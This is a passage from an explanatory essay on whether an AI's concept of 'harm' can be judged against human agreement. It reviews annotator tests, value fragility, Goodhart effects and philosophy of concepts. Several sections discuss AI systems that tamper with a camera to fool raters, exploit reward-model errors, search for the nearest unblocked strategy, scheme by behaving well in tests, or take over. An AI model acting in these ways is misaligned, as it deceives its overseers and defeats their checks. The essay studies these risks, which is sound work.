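2. Count how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. Say that Ben and Cleo both side with the model against Ana on 8 comments and with Ana against the model on 14, and that the other 78 are ties. The model's score is then 0.86 and Ana's is 0.92.
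3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's score, because a model is cheaper than a person. The model beats Ana if its score is higher than what remains, by more than chance would explain:

   ρ(model) > ρ(Ana) − ε.

4. Do the same with Ben left out, and then Cleo, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost more and tend to be more reliable. In the example, Ana matches her colleagues better than the model does, but the allowance determines whether the model beats her in the test. With an allowance of 0.1, the model's 0.86 is above Ana's reduced score of 0.82, but a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the model doesn't beat her. With an allowance of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.002, so it does.

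A company can reasonably accept a slightly worse labeller that costs much less. For the inspector, though, the price of an expert's time is no reason to tolerate a worse concept of harm in a powerful system. Calderon and colleagues recognise that the allowance should also depend on how serious mistakes would be, and they suggest requiring the model to beat more of the annotators when the stakes are high.

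In an analysis of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and all of them failed on every dataset but one when it was below 0.05. These failures don't prove that the models were worse than people. With no allowance, a model has to be significantly better than an annotator to win, so a model exactly as good as the annotator would usually fail.

### How often models pass

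Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, for which experts had compared pairs of chatbot conversations.

The results also varied within datasets. When models assessed replies to queer teenagers asking for support, they all passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but they all failed on four of the other nine questions, which often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. With pictures of skin lesions, they all passed on colour and struggled with shape. A model can therefore be close enough to people on one concept but not on a related one, so a pass on "sensitive" does not show that it also has a good grasp of "harmful".

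A pass can also mean little when one label is much more common than the others. Experts who rated how consistent summaries were with their source gave the top score 89% of the time. The only model to pass on this task without example ratings in its prompt was Mistral-7B, which also gave mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave only top scores would pass too, and they propose giving rare labels more weight. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so the inspector could have the same problem with "harm".

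*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for data in which different people label different items. The test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much this changes chance-corrected agreement across the whole set. By default, a model passes if it increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each pairing.

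One of the datasets, Scruples, contains ethical judgements about real-life anecdotes. Agreement among people was 0.38, and agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.45 when one of three Gemini models replaced a person. This is probably the best evidence so far that machines can meet the human baseline on moral concepts. But no model passed with the standard prompt on a dataset about hate speech, so the result doesn't extend to every concept in the area.

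There is also some evidence that passing goes along with accuracy. Omar and colleagues had the correct labels for one set of images, though no such labels exist for harm. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The allowance in this version grows with human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.9, the model may lower it by 0.01, and if it is 0.2, by 0.08. This is sensible if the aim is to replace one annotator with another, but it makes the standard loosest for the most contested concepts. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Human agreement was exactly 0.20 on DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed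 on it when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one did, because the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

The test also rewards agreeing with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score by always giving the majority's label. If the person left out was in the majority, the model ties with her, and if she was in the minority, more of the others agree with the model than with her. Yet Calderon and colleagues note that when people label hate speech, often only a single annotator from an underrepresented group recognises that a comment is offensive. They suggest giving such annotators more weight, but then someone has to decide whose judgement is better before running the test.

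### Whether a machine lands inside the region

Grace's argument applies only to an AI whose values fall inside the human region, and she doesn't show that they will. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree with her that some small differences are harmless. Let U(s) be how good a state of the world s really is, and U′(s) how good it is by the AI's standards. Suppose that the two are never more than δ apart:

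|U(s) − U′(s)| ≤ δ, for every state s.

An AI that brings about the state it rates highest may overrate that state by up to δ and underrate the best one by up to δ. The state it brings about is therefore at most 2δ worse than the best one, which is a small loss if δ is small.

But the condition has to hold for every state, and Jenner and Treutlein worry more about an AI that is almost perfect in simple cases and completely wrong in others. Their example is the tampered camera from Christiano and colleagues' report. An AI that learns from people's ratings may be right about nearly all normal situations and still score the tampering highly, because the tampered camera fools the raters. People's values don't seem to differ in this way. Presumably everyone would dislike the tampering if they knew about it, so an AI that seeks it out is outside the region, even if it agrees with people about almost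 everything else.

Grace's exception for deceptive systems doesn't cover this case. The AI may have learned to want what people rewarded, without pretending to have any goal it lacks.

An annotator test is unlikely to reveal the problem. If one case in a thousand involves tampering, a random sample of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of including none. A larger sample wouldn't help if the annotators see only the footage, because they would make the same mistake as the model. Omar and colleagues say that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with its annotators. Jenner and Treutlein argue that even a perfect prediction of how people would answer every comparison would not be safe to optimise for.

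They have a similar reply about faces. A system can produce a normal face just by imitating existing examples, but to do better than people at something, it has to search for outcomes that score highly, and the image that a face-recognising network scores highest is not a face. This reply is strong when a system searches hard for the best outcome, but much weaker when it only sorts comments.

### Values and the use of words

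Even without any tampering, a machine that passes an annotator test may still be outside Grace's region, because the test compares labels and the region consists of values. In the earlier table, Ana first said that a painful vaccination doesn't harm a child and a month later said that it does. She may just have started to count brief pain as a harm that is worth it, presumably without turning against vaccination. Two people could also agree about all ten acts but want very different laws, if one would ban cigarettes and the other thinks adults should be free to harm themselves.

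The amount by which people disagree about a word is a poor guide to the size of the region, because some of that disagreement comes from people answering differently on different days, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students sometimes did. Grace's second premise is about where a person might end up after long reflection, and a changed answer on a questionnaire hardly shows that. A developer who lets a machine's values differ from people's by as much as people differ from each other treats this instability as if it were a range of acceptable values.

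The distinction matters less when a system's goal depends directly on the concept. If the inspector's model avoids whatever raises its "harm" direction, whether vaccination counts as harm affects whether the model will support it. Ana and Ben can disagree about the label and both have their children vaccinated, because they weigh harm against other things. A system that only minimises harm doesn't weigh it against anything else, so a difference in labelling that is trivial between two people can change what the system does. For such a system, a human baseline would make more sense if it measured which acts people want the system to avoid rather than which acts they call harmful.

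## The view that human-level agreement is too low a standard for a powerful system

People who think the human baseline is too low argue that two concepts can match on nearly every familiar case and still pick out completely different things at the extremes. Suppose the inspector does measure which acts people want a system to avoid, and her model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. She has compared them only on acts that somebody thought to list. A powerful system with a goal will search for whatever scores highest by its own concepts, which may be something nobody listed.

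### Concepts fitted to the same cases

The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, starts with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

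Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happy" from examples such as a happy millionaire and an unhappy prisoner. She can't tell from these whether happiness is satisfaction with one's life or positive emotion, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. If she is later asked whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, she will still have an opinion, perhaps because of some accident in how she learned the word. Another child may have the opposite opinion. The two could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts differ.

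He thinks the same has happened with moral systems. Utilitarians, religious moralists and people who believe in strict moral rules all say that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because they fitted their systems to the same ordinary cases. Taken to the limit, he says, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone singing to God in giant cubes of semiprecious stones. These are caricatures, but a utilitarian and a monk with unlimited power would plausibly want different universes.

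Alexander doubts his own metaphor, though. It comes from the observation that the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. That person's grip is still very strong, whereas a religious moralist would find a universe of euphoric nerve tissue abominable, not nearly ideal. Alexander therefore suggests another metaphor, a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, which share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the region. Which metaphor is right largely determines whether a small difference between concepts is a nuisance or a disaster.

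### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the view that even a small mismatch between a powerful system's values and human values can be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals inherit human morals reliably and in detail, because human value has several dimensions and losing just one can ruin everything. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of having helped a friend, but not actually helping one, might spend eternity enjoying the feeling.

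In both examples, a value is missing altogether. Yudkowsky says that not every such loss would be fatal. His *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few. That standard is much more forgiving than getting human values exactly right. But Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) quotes another passage, in which Yudkowsky supposes that someone has an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. Yudkowsky claims that the value of the result falls off rapidly as the specification mutates. The examples of missing values give little support to this stronger claim.

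A missing value could be very hard to detect by measuring agreement. A machine that lacked boredom would probably give the usual answers about charity, theft and vaccination, because everyday choices don't include the option of repeating one perfect experience forever. Ana and Ben's disagreement about cigarettes, by contrast, shows up as soon as someone asks them. Comparing a machine with the human baseline could therefore miss an important difference while counting many that may not matter much.

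### How much is lost when two scores are correlated

Suppose that Ana and Ben each score every possible outcome by how good it is, and that each set of scores has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are jointly normal with correlation r, an outcome that Ana scores u has an expected score for Ben of

E[Ben's score | Ana's score = u] = ru.

Ben's actual score varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

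Suppose r is 0.9, and a powerful system picks the outcome that Ana scores highest out of a million, at about 4.9. Ben's expected score for that outcome is about 4.4, give or take 0.44, while his own favourite would have scored about 4.9. On average he loses about a tenth, which is a real loss but far from catastrophic.

Ben can expect the same proportion of his maximum from a harder search. His expected loss, (1 − r)u, grows with u, but so does what he gets. In Barsalou's experiments, different people's typicality ratings correlated at .3 to .6. Even if people's values were no more alike than that, Ben could still expect 30% to 60% of his maximum. If all outcomes were like this, the human baseline would be a reasonable standard even for a powerful system.

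### What a disaster requires

Goodhart's law is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which optimising for a measure can fail. The loss in Ben's case is a mild version, and at least two things could make it much worse.

The correlation may hold only for familiar outcomes. Suppose that a thousand of the million outcomes are unlike anything Ana or Ben has seen. On these, their scores are unrelated, and Ana's vary three times as much as usual. The correlation over the whole million is still about 0.9, because the unfamiliar outcomes are rare. But Ana's highest score is about 4.9 among the familiar outcomes and about 9.7 among the unfamiliar ones. A system that maximises her score will almost certainly choose an unfamiliar outcome, and Ben's expected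 score for it is 0, the same as for an outcome picked at random.

Carlsmith calls this kind of breakdown, known as "extremal Goodhart", the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for value fragility. An outcome picked at random may be very bad, since most arrangements of the matter in the universe presumably contain no one.

The example depends on Ana's scores varying more among the strange outcomes. If they varied no more than usual, the system would choose a familiar outcome 999 times in 1,000, and Ben would be nearly as well off as before. The breakdown matters only when the strange outcomes are numerous or extreme enough that the system chooses one of them. That is plausible for a superintelligence, which could choose among far more arrangements of the world than people have ever considered, but it is an additional assumption.

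The other possibility is that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, let V be how good an outcome really is and X an error independent of V, so that the system sees only V + X. They then suppose that it takes any outcome that scores at least t. If the errors are heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and their tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, then as t grows,

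E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

The system's choices end up no better on average than if it had not selected. But if the errors have very light tails and V has no upper limit, the expected value of V grows without limit.

In this invented example, V is standard normal. The errors are either standard normal too, or so heavy-tailed that the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x greater than 1.

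| Lowest score the system accepts | Expected V, normal errors | Expected V, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

If errors are normally distributed, a score of 10 is far more likely to combine a true value of 5 with an error of 5 than a true value of 0 with an error of 10, so outcomes with high scores are also very good. With heavy-tailed errors, a single huge error is the most likely explanation for a high score. Selecting mildly for high scores still helps, but selecting too strongly removes the benefit.

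Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by penalising a language model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The model can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while barely changing its behaviour and doing no more good than before.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to matter. These results are decent evidence against heavy tails, but both models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers measured the rewards, not the errors.

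They also say that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice, and this may be the bigger problem. As long as errors are independent of V, selection can't do worse on average than no selection. With the tampered camera, the largest errors occur exactly where something has gone wrong, so a system that seeks high scores could do worse than one that chooses at random. If I had to guess, I would say the danger comes more from this kind of breakdown than from heavy tails.

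### The same argument applied to people

Ana and Ben are both human, but the arithmetic would be the same if one of them were a machine. Carlsmith develops this point in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating an optimal experience forever, or with a life of wonderful experiences that have no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, a universe run on their values would be close to worthless. Classical and negative utilitarians are even more alike, with similar bodies, genes and styles of thought. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would want as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer that nothing existed. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so one person's ideal future may have little in it for someone else.

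AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) treats differences in human values as a danger in their own right. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss, and AI could give some people that much power. Grace, the page's main author, has also argued that an AI with values inside the human region would be no worse than other humans. The two arguments are compatible if other humans with that much power would be very bad.

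Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs, because their predictions fail, but doesn't correct goals that merely differ from ours. An AI that reflects on its values with only consistency to guide it could therefore end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to people. Humans start out much more alike than a human and an AI do, and that may well be enough to keep their values close, but he thinks nobody has shown that it is.

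"Atheism" in his title means refusing to trust that anything outside one's control will turn out well. Yudkowsky extends this distrust to AIs but still has some faith in human values. Someone who took the fragility of values completely seriously would trust only his present self, since a book or a love affair might change his values slightly tomorrow. By this standard, Ana couldn't rely even on her later self, because she changed two of her answers within a month.

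Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and thinks plenty of humans would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips. But the argument is a problem for anyone who rejects the human baseline because they think small differences are fatal. Demanding a closer match to human concepts won't help them, because a machine whose concepts matched Ana's perfectly could still be a disaster for Ben.

### Accepting the conclusion, or escaping it

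It isn't absurd to accept that most people with total power would be dangerous to most others. Someone who accepts this has good reason to prevent any person or machine from getting that much power, and less reason to care whose concepts the machine has.

Another response is that people would come to share similar values if they reflected long enough. AI Impacts lists this as a counterargument, and Yudkowsky's account of moral disagreement tends toward the same view. Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The experiments on furniture and finches don't test it, since nobody in them reflected for more than a few minutes. If very different people do converge, it matters how different a mind can be and still reach the same values. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, says it isn't clear that current AI systems'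 personas are far outside the relevant human range.

The remaining option is to deny that values are so fragile. In the comments on *An even deeper atheism*, Matthew Barnett rejects the claim that each new powerful being who doesn't share our values makes us worse off. He thinks this claim lies behind much of the worry about AI. If humans have different values too, it implies that ordinary population growth is bad for the people already alive, which Barnett thinks is plainly false. He doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. He would have a larger share of the power, but there would be less trade and innovation.

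Another commenter replied that this is beside the point, because Carlsmith was writing about someone who becomes dictator of the universe. In ordinary life, the commenter argued, people have a lot in common. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Most people also care about each other to some extent, and a population of mostly sociopaths would be a catastrophe. Barnett answered that people are mostly selfish already, and that laws and trade give selfish people good reasons to treat each other decently. The commenter thought that even laws and trade rely on people not stealing or cheating every time they are sure they can get away with it.

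The critic is right that population growth is weak evidence about dictators, since each newborn has almost no power over everybody else and so nobody's concepts get pushed to an extreme. But Barnett's example shows that a difference in values becomes dangerous when someone can act on it without having to bargain, not by itself. Barnett allows that AIs could be a serious threat if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Another participant raised a better objection to his optimism: over a very long future, the loss from a smaller share of power might exceed the gain from faster growth. Barnett answered that without rapid progress he would be dead long before then.

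Carlsmith also lists values that aren't fragile. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering should be fairly content with a universe of paperclips. An agent that cares even a little about how things go by other people's standards may leave room for what they want. He sympathizes with the worry that such kindness could itself be a narrow target.

A commenter on Alexander's essay suggests a way to use disagreement as protection. One could scale the different moral systems so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, and then choose the outcome whose lowest score under any of them is highest:

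choose the outcome s that maximises minᵢ Uᵢ(s),

where Uᵢ(s) is the score that system i gives to s. This rules out the rats on heroin, since several systems would give them a terrible score. It also means that the system needs several people's concepts and not just their average. But it protects only against dangers that at least one of the systems recognises, and even if they all cover an ordinary case, some of them may have nothing sensible to say about a strange one.

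### Systems that refuse and systems that optimise

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument, current training methods will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards, and the world that best satisfied them would be almost worthless to people. A superintelligence could take over and create that world. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on his old fragility thesis, because he no longer expects AIs to come close enough to human values for a near miss. He expects something more like the earlier example with strange outcomes, where an AI's values are roughly right in training but would be best satisfied by something entirely different.

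Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, accepts for the sake of argument that a system that optimises the long-term future extremely hard must have almost exactly the right values. But he denies that developers need to build such a system. They could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or taking over the world. He thinks this kind of system could be safe even if its concepts were much less human-like.

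Carlsmith compares picking out the photographs of cats from a set with producing the most cat-like image possible. The first task doesn't require a classifier's concept of a cat to be very close to ours. Image classifiers are reliable enough for ordinary use, even though they still make mistakes that no person would make when someone alters a picture to fool them. The second task has the problem that Jenner and Treutlein raised about faces. He thinks refusing dishonest or power-seeking actions is more like the first task, because an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

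Carlsmith's main example is an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Two people can also disagree about honesty in far-fetched situations. If we trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, the fact that Bob's concept of honesty differs slightly from hers is, by itself, a poor reason to expect him to betray us. Schmonesty may likewise be good enough, though Carlsmith admits that its unfamiliarity makes the AI's behaviour harder to predict. Whether we should be as tolerant of a machine as we are of Bob depends on how much its concepts differ from ours.

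Even an AI that did look for the most "schmonest" action might only do something peculiar. Taking over the world would help with almost any goal about the distant future, but it isn't obviously a schmonest thing to do. Carlsmith says he has seen some rather underdeveloped arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong disposition to refuse leads to a takeover. That seems a fair complaint against pessimists, but the lack of such an argument is only weak evidence that these dispositions are robust.

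This reply makes the human baseline more useful than it first appeared. If a system uses "harm" only to reject actions, it might be enough for its judgments to match people's about as well as people's match each other's. But they would have to match on the actions the system might otherwise take, and the inspector's list of ten acts includes none of these.

### When a planner presses on the concept

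The comparison with photographs works less well if the system also has ambitious goals. Nobody chooses the photographs in order to get a dog past the classifier, but a planner looking for the most profitable action will, in effect, test the boundary of "dishonest" over and over. Suppose that a thousand dishonest plans would each earn more than any honest one, and that the system's concept wrongly lets through one dishonest plan in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of these plans gets through is

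1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With only ten such plans, it would be 1%. A concept that is safe in a weak system can therefore be unsafe in one that can generate many more plans.

AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, and Carlsmith treats it as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. He concedes that small errors in a concept are bad when the concept has to restrain some other goal. He hopes to avoid much of the difficulty by limiting the harmful options available to a system, and by making its pursuit of goals depend on instructions, so that if it fails to understand the instructions, it also stops pursuing the goals. A commenter objects that ordinary training would give an AI a drive to finish its task and only a shallow layer of rules on top, so the drive would persist when the rules failed.

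The other big problem is how much weight a refusal, such as a refusal to lie, should carry. If the AI cares too little about honesty, it will lie when it has enough to gain, and if honesty takes absolute priority, it may do nothing useful to avoid saying something false. A perfectly human concept of honesty wouldn't solve this, since people who share the same concept also differ in how much they would need to gain before they lied.

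Carlsmith's argument also assumes that the system isn't scheming, that is, behaving well in tests so that it can act differently later. He is very worried about this and thinks strange drives could easily cause it. He also doesn't claim to know how well an AI's good behaviour when it can't do serious damage will carry over to situations where it can. He takes some comfort from how well the models of the time followed instructions in new situations, but those models had fewer dangerous options than the systems he is worried about. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives, and wants developers to use earlier systems to find a better method quickly.

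The useful cases for the inspector would be the plans that her model rates most highly and that only just pass a check using its "harm" direction. She could ask a varied group of people whether they would allow these plans too. But she first has to get the model to produce them, and a scheming model would have good reason to give her harmless plans instead.

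## The view that people share one concept and apply it differently

Suppose the inspector does get an honest list of plans from her model. One plan releases a chemical into a river, and she asks a hundred people whether it would harm anyone. Sixty say yes and forty say no. The forty may simply be wrong about the plan, so the disagreement need not mean that people have different concepts of harm. People also disagree about whether a particular mushroom is poisonous, and nobody concludes that they have different concepts of poison.

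On this view, experiments like McCloskey and Glucksberg's measure people's conceptions, meaning how each person understands a concept. The concept itself depends on something outside any one person's head, either the things a word refers to or the community that uses it. Agreement with a random person would then be a poor standard for judging a machine's concept of harm, just as it would be for judging the accuracy of a mushroom guide.

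### Elms, gold and water

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known arguments for this view in the 1970s. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and thought of each only as a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm", he was talking about elms, and he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm.

Putnam argued that some people can tell elms from beeches and the rest of us rely on them, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and some sell them, but only a few can test whether a piece of metal is gold. The others can still talk about gold, because someone in the community knows how to recognise it. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

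The world also helps to determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before chemists knew what either liquid was made of, a man on Earth and his double on the other planet could have had all the same thoughts about what each called "water", and no expert on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam argued that the man's word still applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, because "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the local samples.

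On this view, a whole community can be wrong. Suppose a piece of metal passed every test for gold in Archimedes' time but isn't gold. Putnam thought that if Archimedes had called it gold, he would have been making a mistake, not using a different concept. If someone had shown him that it separated into two metals when melted, he would probably have begun to doubt that it was gold. A machine that rejected the metal would have been right, but its answer would be scored as an error against a human baseline drawn from Archimedes' contemporaries.

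The experiment about an animal born to zebras that came to resemble a horse fits this account badly. If "zebra" applies to whatever has the hidden nature of ordinary zebras, most people should have said that the animal was still a zebra, but only a third did. Judgements about bats fit better, since people find bats fairly typical of birds but still deny that bats are birds. Putnam could reply that the majority were wrong, or that they would have changed their minds if a zoologist had corrected them, though the experiment doesn't show whether they would have.

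### A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh

Water and gold have a chemical nature that people can discover. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that a community's conventions can also determine what someone is thinking about. His argument uses a thought experiment with three steps.

1. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
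2. Now imagine that the man has the same body and the same experiences, and hears and utters the same words, right up to the moment when he tells the doctor about his thigh. Only his community is different. Its doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
3. In this second community, the word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has had no other chance to pick up the notion. He therefore doesn't have the false belief that there is arthritis in his thigh. He has a different belief, which may be true.

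The man himself is the same in both cases, so the difference in what he believes must come from his community. The general thesis is usually called anti-individualism, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*. A review of Burge's collection *Foundations of Mind* contrasts his position with Putnam's remark that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Burge holds that meanings are in the head, but that which meanings they are depends partly on what is outside it.

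The man seems to have been trying all along to talk about the disease that doctors call arthritis. The best evidence for this is that he accepts the doctor's correction. One could object that he has his own concept, which covers disease in the thighs as well as the joints, and that what he said was true under that concept. The doctor would then have misunderstood him rather than corrected him.

People don't accept every correction so readily, though. Someone who thinks a humiliating story harms its victim is unlikely to change her mind because a dictionary defines harm as physical injury. She may decide the dictionary is wrong. Burge's argument is most convincing for words on which most people would accept correction, and "harm" may not be one of them.

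### What the machine should match

Putnam's argument suggests checking a machine's classifications against the things themselves. A developer would test a gold classifier on metal that a laboratory has analysed, and ignore what most people call gold. Burge's argument suggests checking them against the judgments of the people other speakers defer to, such as rheumatologists for arthritis.

These standards can give very different results from a human baseline. Suppose two laypeople agree with each other on 70 out of 100 cases of possible arthritis. A machine agrees with the average layperson on only 60 of them, but with a panel of rheumatologists on 97. The machine does worse than the human baseline, even though it judges arthritis far better than the laypeople do.

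Sharing a concept in this sense may be fairly easy. The man with the painful thigh has the same concept as his doctor, even though he is badly wrong about where the disease can occur. Putnam did set a minimum. Someone who points to a snowball and asks if it is a tiger hasn't acquired the word "tiger". English speakers are expected to know that tigers typically have stripes, but not to know the shape of an elm's leaves.

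The inspector could therefore establish that her model shares the human concept of harm and still not know which acts it would avoid. As Durstewitz points out, people's private understandings shape their inferences and behaviour even when those understandings are mistaken. The two men in Burge's example behave identically until the doctor speaks, although one has a concept that the other lacks. If the argument extends to machines, two identical networks could have different concepts because of the communities around them, but they would still choose the same plans. To predict what a network will do, the inspector needs to know its conception, regardless of which concept that conception belongs to.

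### Whether a machine can share a concept by deference

A machine might accept a doctor's correction, as the man does. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, Butlin (2021) asks whether a system that deals with the world only through text could have the concepts it needs to understand human language. His main example is a medical chatbot that asks users about their symptoms and recommends what to do. The chatbot has never had a headache, so it may understand headaches poorly, but people can also have concepts of things they understand poorly.

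Butlin's first condition is that the system must represent the thing itself. He thinks what a system represents depends on its function, meaning what its makers built or trained it to do. The chatbot has to keep track of whether a user has a rash, or it will give bad advice. The function of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was only to continue a text in a likely way, and he thinks it needed to represent only words to do this. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but Butlin's explanation is that likely sequences of words often match the facts. Other uses that people find for GPT-3 don't affect what it represents, on his account, because they didn't shape it.

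Many language models may meet this condition, because developers now routinely train them further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, which could give them functions that concern the world. The condition is also debatable, because a network that predicts text about rashes well might do so by representing rashes, even if its developers did not intend it to.

Butlin's second condition is that the system must be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that a user's ankle is swollen and that her calf is red, it must also be able to represent that her ankle is red and her calf is swollen. It should be able to do this without being told that they are, for example when it forms a hypothesis and asks a question to test it. Butlin expects useful chatbots to meet this condition, since they would have to deal with unusual combinations of symptoms.

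The system's concept must also have the same extension as the human one. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of how people manage this through language, and Butlin argues that each would work for a chatbot:

- People defer to experts, which means that they are disposed to change how they use a word when they learn that experts use it differently. Suppose a chatbot calls a drawing in marker pen on someone's skin a tattoo. If the user corrects it and it changes how it uses the word, it is deferring in the required way.
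- People take it for granted that a word refers to the same thing when others use it as when they use it themselves. A chatbot could treat a patient's word "shingles" in the same way unless something suggested that the patient meant something else.
- People rely on each other's reports to keep track of things, much as they rely on scientific instruments. A chatbot whose internal symbol becomes active when users report headaches could track headaches, even if some of the reports are wrong.

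Some philosophers think there is a concept of pain that only someone who has felt pain can have. Butlin doubts this. He argues that even if they are right, a system could have another concept of pain that is good enough for understanding the word, just as Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, could presumably understand "red". For a medical chatbot, it probably matters more that its concept covers the user's pain than that the chatbot has felt pain itself. The pain direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted did not respond to users' suffering, though the models may have represented that suffering elsewhere.

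Butlin's argument is about understanding language, and it gives much less reassurance about the concepts that control what a system does. Deference connects a system's concept to a word, but the inspector found a direction that affects her model's plans and only guessed that it corresponds to the word "harm". The model might accept every correction to its use of "harm" in conversation while the direction, and therefore its plans, stayed the same. She could check by giving the model good evidence that an act it treats as harmless injures people. If the model starts calling the act harmful but its planning doesn't change, its deference doesn't extend to the concept it plans with.

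It also matters what the system defers to. The man wants to know whether he has arthritis, so he would gain nothing by bribing his doctor to say he does. A system that aims for experts to call its plans harmless could succeed by misleading them, like the system that tampers with the camera in Christiano and colleagues' report. Deference is safe only if the system aims for the quality the experts are trying to judge, and we can't tell from their verdicts alone whether it does.

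### Natural latents

Putnam's account works best when the world contains something for different people to discover. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, such as the temperature of a gas, are a related mathematical idea. A hidden variable Λ behind two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, is natural if it meets two conditions.

Mediation means that Λ accounts for any connection between X₁ and X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

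Redundancy means that either part alone reveals Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), with probability 1.

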